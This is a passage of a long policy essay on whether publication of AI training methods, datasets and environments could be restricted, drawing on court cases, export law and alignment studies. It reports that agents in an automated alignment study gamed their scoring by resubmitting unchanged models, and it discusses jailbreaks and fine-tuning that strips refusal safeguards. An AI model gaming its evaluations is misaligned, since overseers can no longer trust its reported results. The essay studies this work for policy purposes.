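The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds courts in its region. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, challenged the export rules that restricted it. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh this protection if the government proves the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

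In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. This is probably the best precedent for a regulator who wants to restrict training code.

The most recent appellate ruling concerns 3D-printed guns. New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone except a licensed manufacturer the digital instructions for printing a firearm (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, sued and lost in the Third Circuit (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The judges accepted that the Constitution can protect code but found that the company had not shown its own code to be expressive (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026).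 In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness to be protected.

The answer will matter more for files than for papers:

| Material | Closest US precedents | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on a training method | *Progressive*, *Bernstein* | Strong protection, unless the government can prove grave and immediate harm |
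| Training code | *Bernstein*, *Junger*, *Corley*, *Defense Distributed* | Probably protected, but easier to restrict because of what it does |
| Dataset of traces or trajectories | *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) | Unsettled |
| Environment | None close | Mixed, since people can read the task and tests, but the container is mostly compiled software |

In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that limited the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing, and said there was a strong argument that such records are speech. A developer that publishes trajectories could make the same argument about its files, which are readable text. The government would reply that nobody reads 100,000 trajectories and that their purpose is to adjust a model's weights. Developers could strengthen their position by publishing each dataset with a paper that discusses it, as most academic groups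 already do.

### Export rules and bills in Congress

US export law already covers a great deal of technical knowledge. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, telling a foreign national about a controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. If the regulations had no exceptions, a professor who taught a controlled method to a class with foreign students would need a licence.

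Two exclusions prevent this. One covers published information, which is technology or software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, including through a public website. The other covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. A company's private training method does not qualify as fundamental research, but the company can generally make it published information by publishing it.

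The same principle appears in National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985. It directs agencies to leave the products of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to use classification where national security requires control. Both protections are weaker than the First Amendment because a president can revoke a directive and the Commerce Department can rewrite its exclusions, as it did when it denied them to encryption software in 1996. The department could try the same with AI training code, but it would face the arguments Bernstein made.

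The main US actions of 2025 and 2026 have concerned models rather than published methods. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the Commerce Department abandoned it that May. In June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) discusses the order as unprecedented. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order within three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) attributes the reversal partly to the availability of similar models elsewhere. Availability elsewhere would be an even bigger problem for restrictions on a method that several laboratories know.

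Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would go much further. It has not become law. Senator Hawley's office presented it as a response to DeepSeek. The bill would ban:

- importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, or exporting any to China;
- AI research in China or with Chinese institutions;
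- intentionally transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from China.

Companies that broke the research rules could face fines of $100 million, and individuals $1 million. Violating the import and export bans would carry the criminal penalties of existing export law, including up to 20 years in prison.

The Hawley bill has no exception for published work. An American who downloaded DAPO's code, written largely at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, could be importing Chinese intellectual property. It is less clear whether an American who posts a paper publicly has transferred it "directly" to China. The bill's definition of AI includes any automated process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which would cover a spreadsheet. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argue that the bill would harm American innovation and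 technical leadership. The bill would also fail to create a tool-only regime, because Americans could still publish recipes for one another, and anyone in a third country could forward them to China.

### The European Union and China

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be free of constraint, though governments may impose limits that are necessary and proportionate. The EU's export rules for goods and technology with military uses do not cover basic scientific research or information in the public domain. The AI Act mostly encourages disclosure, since it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. It also exempts models made only for scientific research.

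The exclusion for basic research can be narrow. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the American journal *Science* a paper on how bird flu could spread between mammals. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that his work was not basic research, because it had a practical aim. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. Nearly every paper on training agents has a practical aim, so the exclusion might not protect these papers if a European government put such methods on its control list.

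China's government could restrict publication with much less legal difficulty, because Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating freedom of speech. Since 2020 it has required a licence to export some forms of AI, such as personalised recommendation and the analysis of speech and text. The regulations define an export as a transfer through trade, investment or technical cooperation, so they may not apply to a free upload. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI have continued to publish. A shared rule would therefore be easier to adopt in China, whose companies now publish many of the best recipes, than in the United States, where courts could strike it down after China had agreed to it.

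### Earlier attempts to hold back research

Governments and scientists have tried to limit what researchers publish or study several times, with mixed results.

| Attempt | What they held back | For how long | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physicists, from 1940 | Papers on fission | The war years | Probably helped |
| Invention Secrecy Act, 1951 | Patent applications | One year at a time, sometimes for decades | Yes, for inventors who apply for a patent |
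| Review of cryptography papers, from 1981 | Details that the National Security Agency (NSA) objected to | No fixed period | Had little effect on the field |
| Pause before the Asilomar conference, 1974–75 | Certain genetic experiments, but no papers | About seven months | Yes |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Methods and mutations | About five to six months | No, both papers came out with their methods |

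The best case for secrecy is the first one Mark and Scher describe, in which physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding results in early 1940. One unpublished paper reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. No one can know how much difference the American paper would have made if published. The physicists were also a small group facing a common enemy, and the discovery of fission itself was already public.

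The Invention Secrecy Act lets the US government order an inventor not to disclose an invention described in a patent application. Several thousand of these secrecy orders are in force. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device, and the government withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested. The law is nearly useless against AI papers because it doesn't apply to researchers who never seek a patent.

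The closest comparison is with cryptography research. After several years of conflict with the NSA, a committee of academics and officials proposed in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Some did, but nobody had to comply with the agency's requests. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by its employee Ralph Merkle, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it to an internet discussion group. The arrangement failed if anyone who had seen a paper chose to release it.

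Biologists had more success restricting experiments than papers. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading geneticists asked colleagues to stop some kinds of experiments that combined DNA from different species. Laboratories apparently complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar precautions a condition of its grants. Most laboratories depended on that money and so had good reason to obey, although one in San Francisco broke the rules in 1977. AI companies do not depend on government grants, and under a similar pause their employees would give up a product as well as a publication.

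In late 2011, a US advisory board reviewed two bird flu papers, Fouchier's and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory in Wisconsin. The board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. But Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, reviewers had copies of the manuscripts, and officials found no practical way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. The board reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after seeing revised versions. Flu researchers separately paused such experiments for about a year.

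Restrictions have thus worked best in small fields where most researchers agreed with them or depended on a single funder. AI research is a far larger field. NeurIPS, one of several major conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025.

### Defining a forbidden method

If a regulator banned publications on GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, the ban would not cover the different formula Moonshot used for Kimi K2. The regulator could instead ban any method that compares a model's attempts with their average and reinforces the better ones. That would cover much of the textbook material on reinforcement learning, including techniques from the early 1990s that engineers use for robots and games.

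A definition based on results, such as one covering any method that makes general-purpose agents much more capable, would be harder to evade. But nobody could tell whether a method met it just by reading the paper. Ignoring attempts that ran over the length limit, for example, helped the DAPO team but hurt Mercor's agent. To classify a dataset, officials would have to train a model on it, and the answer would change with the base model.

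Environments are even harder to define, because they are built from ordinary software. A project with a bug report, a fix and some tests already contains most of what a training task needs. A ban could cover finished collections of tasks, but governments could hardly forbid programmers from publishing tests.

MIRI's draft would let officials classify research topics as they arise, so it doesn't need a precise definition in advance. In the United States, though, broad official discretion was one of the main reasons Bernstein won. A regulator must therefore choose between a precise rule that researchers can work around and a flexible one that a court may strike down. Vague rules also deter lawful work. The Ninth Circuit found evidence that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming later licence applications.

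### New papers and old files

Stopping new publications would be easier than recalling old ones, because most researchers rely on a few services. They post papers on arXiv, code on GitHub and datasets on Hugging Face, and they need conferences to advance their careers. Congress could put legal pressure on all of these services and conferences. The US law that shields websites from most liability for their users' posts does not protect them from federal criminal charges.

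The services are not equipped to do this screening. arXiv receives more than 20,000 papers a month, and its volunteer moderators check mainly whether a paper is on topic and looks like real research. If a screening program flagged 5% of the papers sent to NeurIPS in 2025, officials would have had more than 1,000 to judge from that conference alone. Researchers could also publish on ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face run by Alibaba, or on a private website. A rule covering only American services would inconvenience researchers who obey it and delay readers only briefly.

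A regulator could order hosts to delete files already online, but mirrors and private copies would remain. A programmer who copies a GitHub project normally gets its whole history as well as the latest version. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Datasets and code have even fewer chokepoints because storing them requires no special hardware.

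Two earlier recalls show that deleting published files achieves little. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed to remove its first printable gun. People had downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and file-sharing sites kept them available. In December 2023 the German nonprofit LAION withdrew a huge dataset of links to images after Stanford researchers found that some of the links led to child abuse material. Conditions for a recall were very favorable, because the publisher cooperated and the material was illegal almost everywhere, but LAION still could not delete other people's copies.

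After a recall, organisations that obey the law and have something to lose, such as universities and licensed companies, would still delete their copies. An auditor could check whether a company's training system still used a banned dataset. The files would survive mainly with the people the rule is meant to stop: individuals, foreign groups and anyone willing to break the law.

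## Costs to alignment research and to reproducibility

Universities and nonprofits are among the organisations most likely to obey a publication ban, and many of them work on making AI safer. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, for example by not deceiving their users. How much a ban would hurt a project depends on what the researchers need from the model they study.

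Some alignment research requires only sending messages to a model. Petri, a free auditing program, puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and grades the replies. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used it to score Anthropic's released Claude Opus 4.8. Such audits could continue under a ban on publishing training methods, because an auditor doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model.

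Other researchers need the weights because they want to change the model or study its internals. In most of their study, Chen and colleagues had AI agents retrain small open-weight models to behave better. A ban on publishing methods would leave researchers with the weights they already have but could stop them from telling anyone which training worked.

The projects most at risk need the training data and the recipe, either to search the data or to change it and retrain. A ban could take away their access to these materials and their right to publish the results.

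### Models that never learned about biological weapons

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, and anyone with the weights can undo that in a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model resists such fine-tuning for longer if its training data never included the dangerous material. The team came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

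The team had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, went directly into the training set. The strictest filter discarded the rest. A looser filter used a small classifier to recover harmless documents in the last phase of training.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. By the usual formula, each run took

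6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP,

which would cost roughly $40,000 at Olmo 3's rate. A nonprofit can afford that if the corpus is free. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would have to approve each run.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about biological threats, they scored near chance when they couldn't see a list of possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text broke a leading post-training safeguard but didn't reduce the filtered models' ignorance of biological threats.

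Filtering is far from a complete defence. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, or about $100 of computing at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data, since the dataset they used cost its makers more than $200,000. The filtered models could also use dangerous information in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood this combined with fine-tuning.

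Several large companies have said that they filter harmful content out of their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what it removed, how it did so, or how well the filter worked. Outsiders therefore had to run their own experiment to learn how much protection filtering gives.

A tool-only regime would also benefit from experiments with filtering training data, because it needs models that stay passive after someone modifies them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Skill as an agent is probably more like a tendency, since it draws on ordinary code and instructions throughout the corpus. To test this, researchers would have to train models from scratch with an open corpus and recipe, which a ban would make harder to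 get.

### Looking up the training text

An open corpus also lets people check where a model might have learned something. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compares a response from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models with everything the model trained on, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The program highlights passages that appear word for word in the training text and shows the documents that contain them.

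Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary instead of reading the whole corpus for every response. It keeps the longest and rarest matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and takes about 4.5 seconds on average. In one example, OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, and the program found one line of the calculation in the model's post-training data.

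Liu and colleagues point out that a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming a program's variables breaks up long matches, so OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens.

Other researchers have still found uses for OLMoTrace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies it to OLMo 2's answers to moral questions in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decisions, so the model was probably not just repeating verdicts from its training data.

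A company could run the same free program on its private training data, but outsiders can't. For most models, they have to rely on indirect tests, like the one Wu and colleagues used to look for memorised MATH-500 problems.

### Agents that repair alignment failures

Chen and colleagues, of Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, chose ten alignment failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The rules forbade using benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's outputs.

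On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.25. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine the improvements on the three to five benchmarks for each failure, so the result is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

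For all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

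A small group could do work like this. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in fees, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of chips. But the group would need weights to train and published methods to start from. Four other agents had first surveyed the literature, and most of the resulting methods were variations on known ones. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In one trial on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

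### Re-testing published gains

A publication ban would also make it harder to find out which published results are wrong. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested small reasoning models whose developers had reported large gains in mathematics. The team ran every model on the same rented hardware with the same software, and averaged ten runs on the smallest benchmarks.

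| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | None | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 30.5 | 26.0 |

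(Each model with further training started from the nearest untrained one above it.)

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the re-test found no statistically significant improvement. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 competition but none on the 2025 one, which suggests its developers had fitted it to the older test. The gains from DeepScaleR and from fine-tuning on traces persisted in the re-test. These results date from April 2025 and cover small models, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning at a company like Microsoft today.

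Luck explains many of the false gains. AIME has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. A model's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Suppose two equally good models each have a standard deviation of 5 points. If a researcher tests each model once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5 × √2 ≈ 7 points, so one model will appear at least 7 points better about a third of the time. If the researcher averages ten runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 2.2 points, and a gap of at least 7 points will appear less than 1% of the time.

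In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating, Chen and colleagues' agents exploited this kind of noise by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

To find an error caused by luck, another team has to run the model again. Errors in the test procedure are harder to find without the developer's code, because a paper may not mention the settings used. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores also depended on the prompt format, the limit on answer length and the type of machine, which alone moved one model's score by up to 8 points. Only a search of the training data can show whether test questions leaked into it, because repeating the test would produce the same inflated score. A fault in the training program can be invisible in the final score, like the Search-R1 bug that trained a model on text it should have ignored.

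The random-reward experiments with Qwen models also depended on public weights and code. Regulators would need similar checks to confirm that a model stays passive after further training.

### What developers disclose

Most large companies already publish too little for this kind of checking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure about their main model. The average was 41, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14.

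Training data was among the weakest areas. Eight companies disclosed none of the five basic facts about it that the index covers, such as its size and languages. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Two companies published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM released code for training its model. Companies that released downloadable weights weren't necessarily open about anything else. Three of them, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the overall mean.

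The average was 58 a year earlier, but the drop is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same and some became stricter. Some reversals were real, such as AI21 Labs publishing its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

The index leaves out nonprofits and universities, which publish some of the most complete recipes. Still, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A ban would therefore mostly affect the minority whose work outsiders can check.

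### Private work and vetted access

Supporters of a ban can reply that much of the most important alignment work already happens inside the large laboratories, which have the models that most need it. For example, in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. About 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. A publication ban would not have prevented this experiment, which no outsider could have run because Anthropic has never published the early version's weights.

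But private work is harder to trust. Only three of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how well their safeguards worked, and none published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents could contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor their human colleagues notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The laboratory would then be confident in a model it had failed to align. Outside reviewers might miss the same errors, but they would bring different assumptions and have less to gain from a good result.

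Laboratories could give approved outsiders access to unpublished code and data. Such access would preserve some of the checking, especially by bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. It would help less with projects like the Tübingen re-tests, which needed nobody's permission and embarrassed some of the developers involved. It also would not directly help a team like O'Brien's, which needed a corpus it could alter and chips to train on rather than access to a finished model.

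### When alignment research raises capability

Alignment research can also help people build more capable systems, and this is the best argument against exempting it from a ban. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to write answers the reward model rates highly. Researchers developed RLHF to make models more helpful, honest and harmless. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) cites an experiment in which a model trained this way also did better than its base model on virtually all evaluations.

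RLHF is closely related to the methods behind current agents. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind R1-Zero, as a variant of RLHF that replaces the second model with an automatic check. A rule that exempted RLHF as safety research in 2022 would have allowed publication of most of the methods that there is now reason to restrict under a tool-only regime.

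A tool can become a useful agent just by getting more reliable. Reinforcement learning would therefore still be a concern for regulators even if it only changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, as research cited in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests.

*The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on feedback from specialists, gives safety as its motive but says that the work might also contribute to gains in capability.

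### Could a ban exempt safety research?

An exemption based on the researchers' purpose would be easy to abuse. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that companies can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress by choosing safety metrics on which scores rise with capability. Under a ban, they would have a legal reason to do this as well as a commercial one.

A better rule would look at measured effects. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests plotting a safety measure against general capability, to see whether a method improves the first without much changing the second. Some work on detecting unusual inputs passes this test. Applied to the research discussed here, it would give mixed results:

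| Work | Does it improve safety without raising general capability? | What publication also gives people who build agents |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Yes, on the benchmarks used | A corpus and recipe for training from scratch |
| OLMoTrace | It doesn't change the model | The training text that it searches |
| Automated alignment study | Probably, though the checks looked only for losses of capability | A program that searches for better training methods |
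| RLHF | No | A general way to improve models |
| *A Sober Look* | It tests other people's models | Evidence of which training methods work |

The test would have excluded RLHF, the most widely used alignment method of its time. It would allow the findings of *Deep Ignorance* and the automated alignment study, but a capability researcher could use other things those projects released. Someone could replace the deception benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' program with software tasks and have it look for ways to train a better agent. The Tübingen results fall outside any exemption for safety research, and they could keep an agent builder from wasting months on a method that doesn't work.

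Officials would also have to decide which capabilities to measure. Chen and colleagues tested mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, so they could have missed an improvement in agent skills.

An exemption seems workable for findings, audits and test results, which show how a model behaves but give little help in training one. It is much less workable for code and corpora, because the same files are useful whatever the user's motive. Researchers can also choose to withhold only part of a release. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents that their filter had removed, which would have been a convenient collection for an attacker. They could do this because the dangerous part was a small share of the data. Removing a similarly small part of OLMoTrace's 4.6 trillion tokens would not make the rest useless for training.

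### Who would bear the cost

Large laboratories would lose least because they have their own data, code and models. They would mainly miss ideas from outside, such as the published methods that Chen and colleagues' agents built on. Government institutes would probably lose the next least, since those whose governments have influence over a leading laboratory can negotiate access.

A ban on publishing methods and data would hurt universities and nonprofits most. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute exist largely to publish such material. The Tübingen team used rented machines with one Nvidia A100 chip each, which was enough only because it could download other groups' models. Under a ban, such a team could still re-test old weights, but developers would have less reason to release new ones if they couldn't explain how they had made them.

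Countries would be divided in a similar way. Researchers in the United States, Britain and China could seek work at a large laboratory or a national institute. Most other countries have no leading laboratory, and their researchers rely on what foreigners publish. The Swiss team behind Apertus could still train models on its public supercomputer, but it would lose access to other groups' new recipes and the right to share its own.

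Evidence on poorer countries and smaller languages is thin, but Mozilla describes two projects that suggest what could be lost. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers without a phone signal use a small model on their handsets to diagnose disease in cassava leaves. Both are narrow tools of the kind a tool-only regime is supposed to encourage, and MIRI's exemption for specific applications might cover them. If their builders rely on general methods developed elsewhere, they could keep using their current methods but would get improvements only when a company found it worthwhile to sell them.

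## Narrower rules for particular kinds of publication

A government could leave most training methods and data open and make rules only for the releases that worry it most. Such rules could change what a developer releases, when, and to whom. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) distinguishes these three choices.

### Delayed publication

The latest case of withheld findings is in cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. Secrecy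 is useful here because it gives people who run computer systems time to switch to newer encryption, as both companies plan to do by mid-2027.

Delaying publication of a training recipe helps defenders less than delaying disclosure of a software vulnerability, because no patch can protect against a better way to train agents. Regulators could still use the delay to test the method on older open-weight models and, if necessary, lower a compute threshold before the recipe is published. OpenAI similarly used the staged release of GPT-2 to study each size of the model.

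Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a capability by a factor of *g* each year. A delay of *d* years then leaves outsiders needing

*g*ᵈ

times as much compute as people with the newest methods. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly fall, a six-month delay gives 6^0.5 ≈ 2.4. The gap stays at 2.4 because every paper eventually comes out, whereas under a permanent ban it could grow each year. Even 2.4 is an upper limit, since outsiders work some methods out for themselves, as the DAPO team did.

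Researchers who wait to publish can lose credit and the chance to do follow-up work, as *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) points out. A register that dated each paper on submission would protect their credit, but other groups would still have to wait for the results.

### Review before release

Under a review rule, someone other than the researchers reads the work before publication and can approve it, ask for cuts or postpone it. Conferences have tried this. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 after consulting ethics advisers. But a conference can't stop researchers from posting a rejected paper online, and many companies publish without a conference or journal.

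China is considering a version run by the state. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and agents, to its export control list (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The draft leaves out anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A ministry spokesperson told Xie and Huang that developers who open-source AI technology would get easier treatment, such as automatic licences, and could generally export as soon as they filed (*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). The draft thus treats open-sourcing as a kind of export, whereas the older rules left unclear whether it was one. Officials would get a record of new releases but would seldom block one.

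A stricter reviewer could abuse its power. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warns that organisations could call a finding dangerous to suppress it for their own benefit, and that secrecy could push people to rebuild systems secretly without proper controls. Independent reviewers, short deadlines and written reasons would reduce the first risk, and American courts would probably demand similar safeguards. The number of papers is a bigger obstacle, because reviewers could manage a few large releases in listed fields, such as collections of hacking tasks, but not every paper on reinforcement learning.

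### Vetted access

With vetted access, a host keeps the files and decides who may use them after checking each applicant's identity and purpose. Researchers already work with sensitive health records under controls like these. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to treat some biological data the same way, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of data on pathogens and regularly reassess the restrictions. The plan has five levels, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories, and each adds controls to the one below. Early evidence suggests that access to such data matters. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. When outside researchers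 fine-tuned it on some of those viruses, it got better at predicting the sequences of others.

Vetting would be most burdensome in an emergency, when many new researchers need data at once. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem for the biological plan. Funders could reduce the everyday burden by providing cheap or free computing to developers who follow the access rules, as NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends.

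This approach suits environments better than datasets. A host could run the containers itself and let an approved user's agent connect over the internet. The agent would receive its rewards and the results of its commands, but the user would never hold the hidden tests. The user could still record the agent's trajectories. A dataset is harder to withhold because the training program has to read all of it. The host would have to hand over a copy or train the user's model itself, and the finished weights would then retain much of what the model learned from the data.

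### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also publish nearly everything and remove only the dangerous subject matter. Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by giving its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, much more post-training. The model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its mid-training data and security tasks among its reinforcement learning environments. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept the general programming material.

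Moonshot compared the released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the agent chose. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

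The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still improved on Kimi K3 by 47.7 points, 83% of the uncut version's 57.2-point gain. General programming skill therefore seems to carry over strongly to hacking, which also requires an agent to read unfamiliar code, run it and work out why it fails.

The 83% probably overstates how much carried over. Moonshot may have missed some security material, and the cuts could not undo the original pretraining of Kimi K3, the model it built on. The uncut version also scored close to perfect, so a harder test might have shown a larger difference.

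Kimi K3 is evidence that general skill doesn't always carry over. British and American government institutes found it far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, although it set a new high among open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if the teacher models' outputs contained little hacking, since a student model can copy only the outputs it is trained on.

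Removal worked better in *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered out specialised facts about biological threats from the start of pretraining. Removal suits subjects that a model can't work out from the rest of its training, so it is poorly suited to hacking.

Moonshot made the decision itself and said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from above that model's to below it. A regulator could require every developer to run this kind of comparison before releasing a model or dataset, and could set the acceptable score.

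### Limits on attack environments

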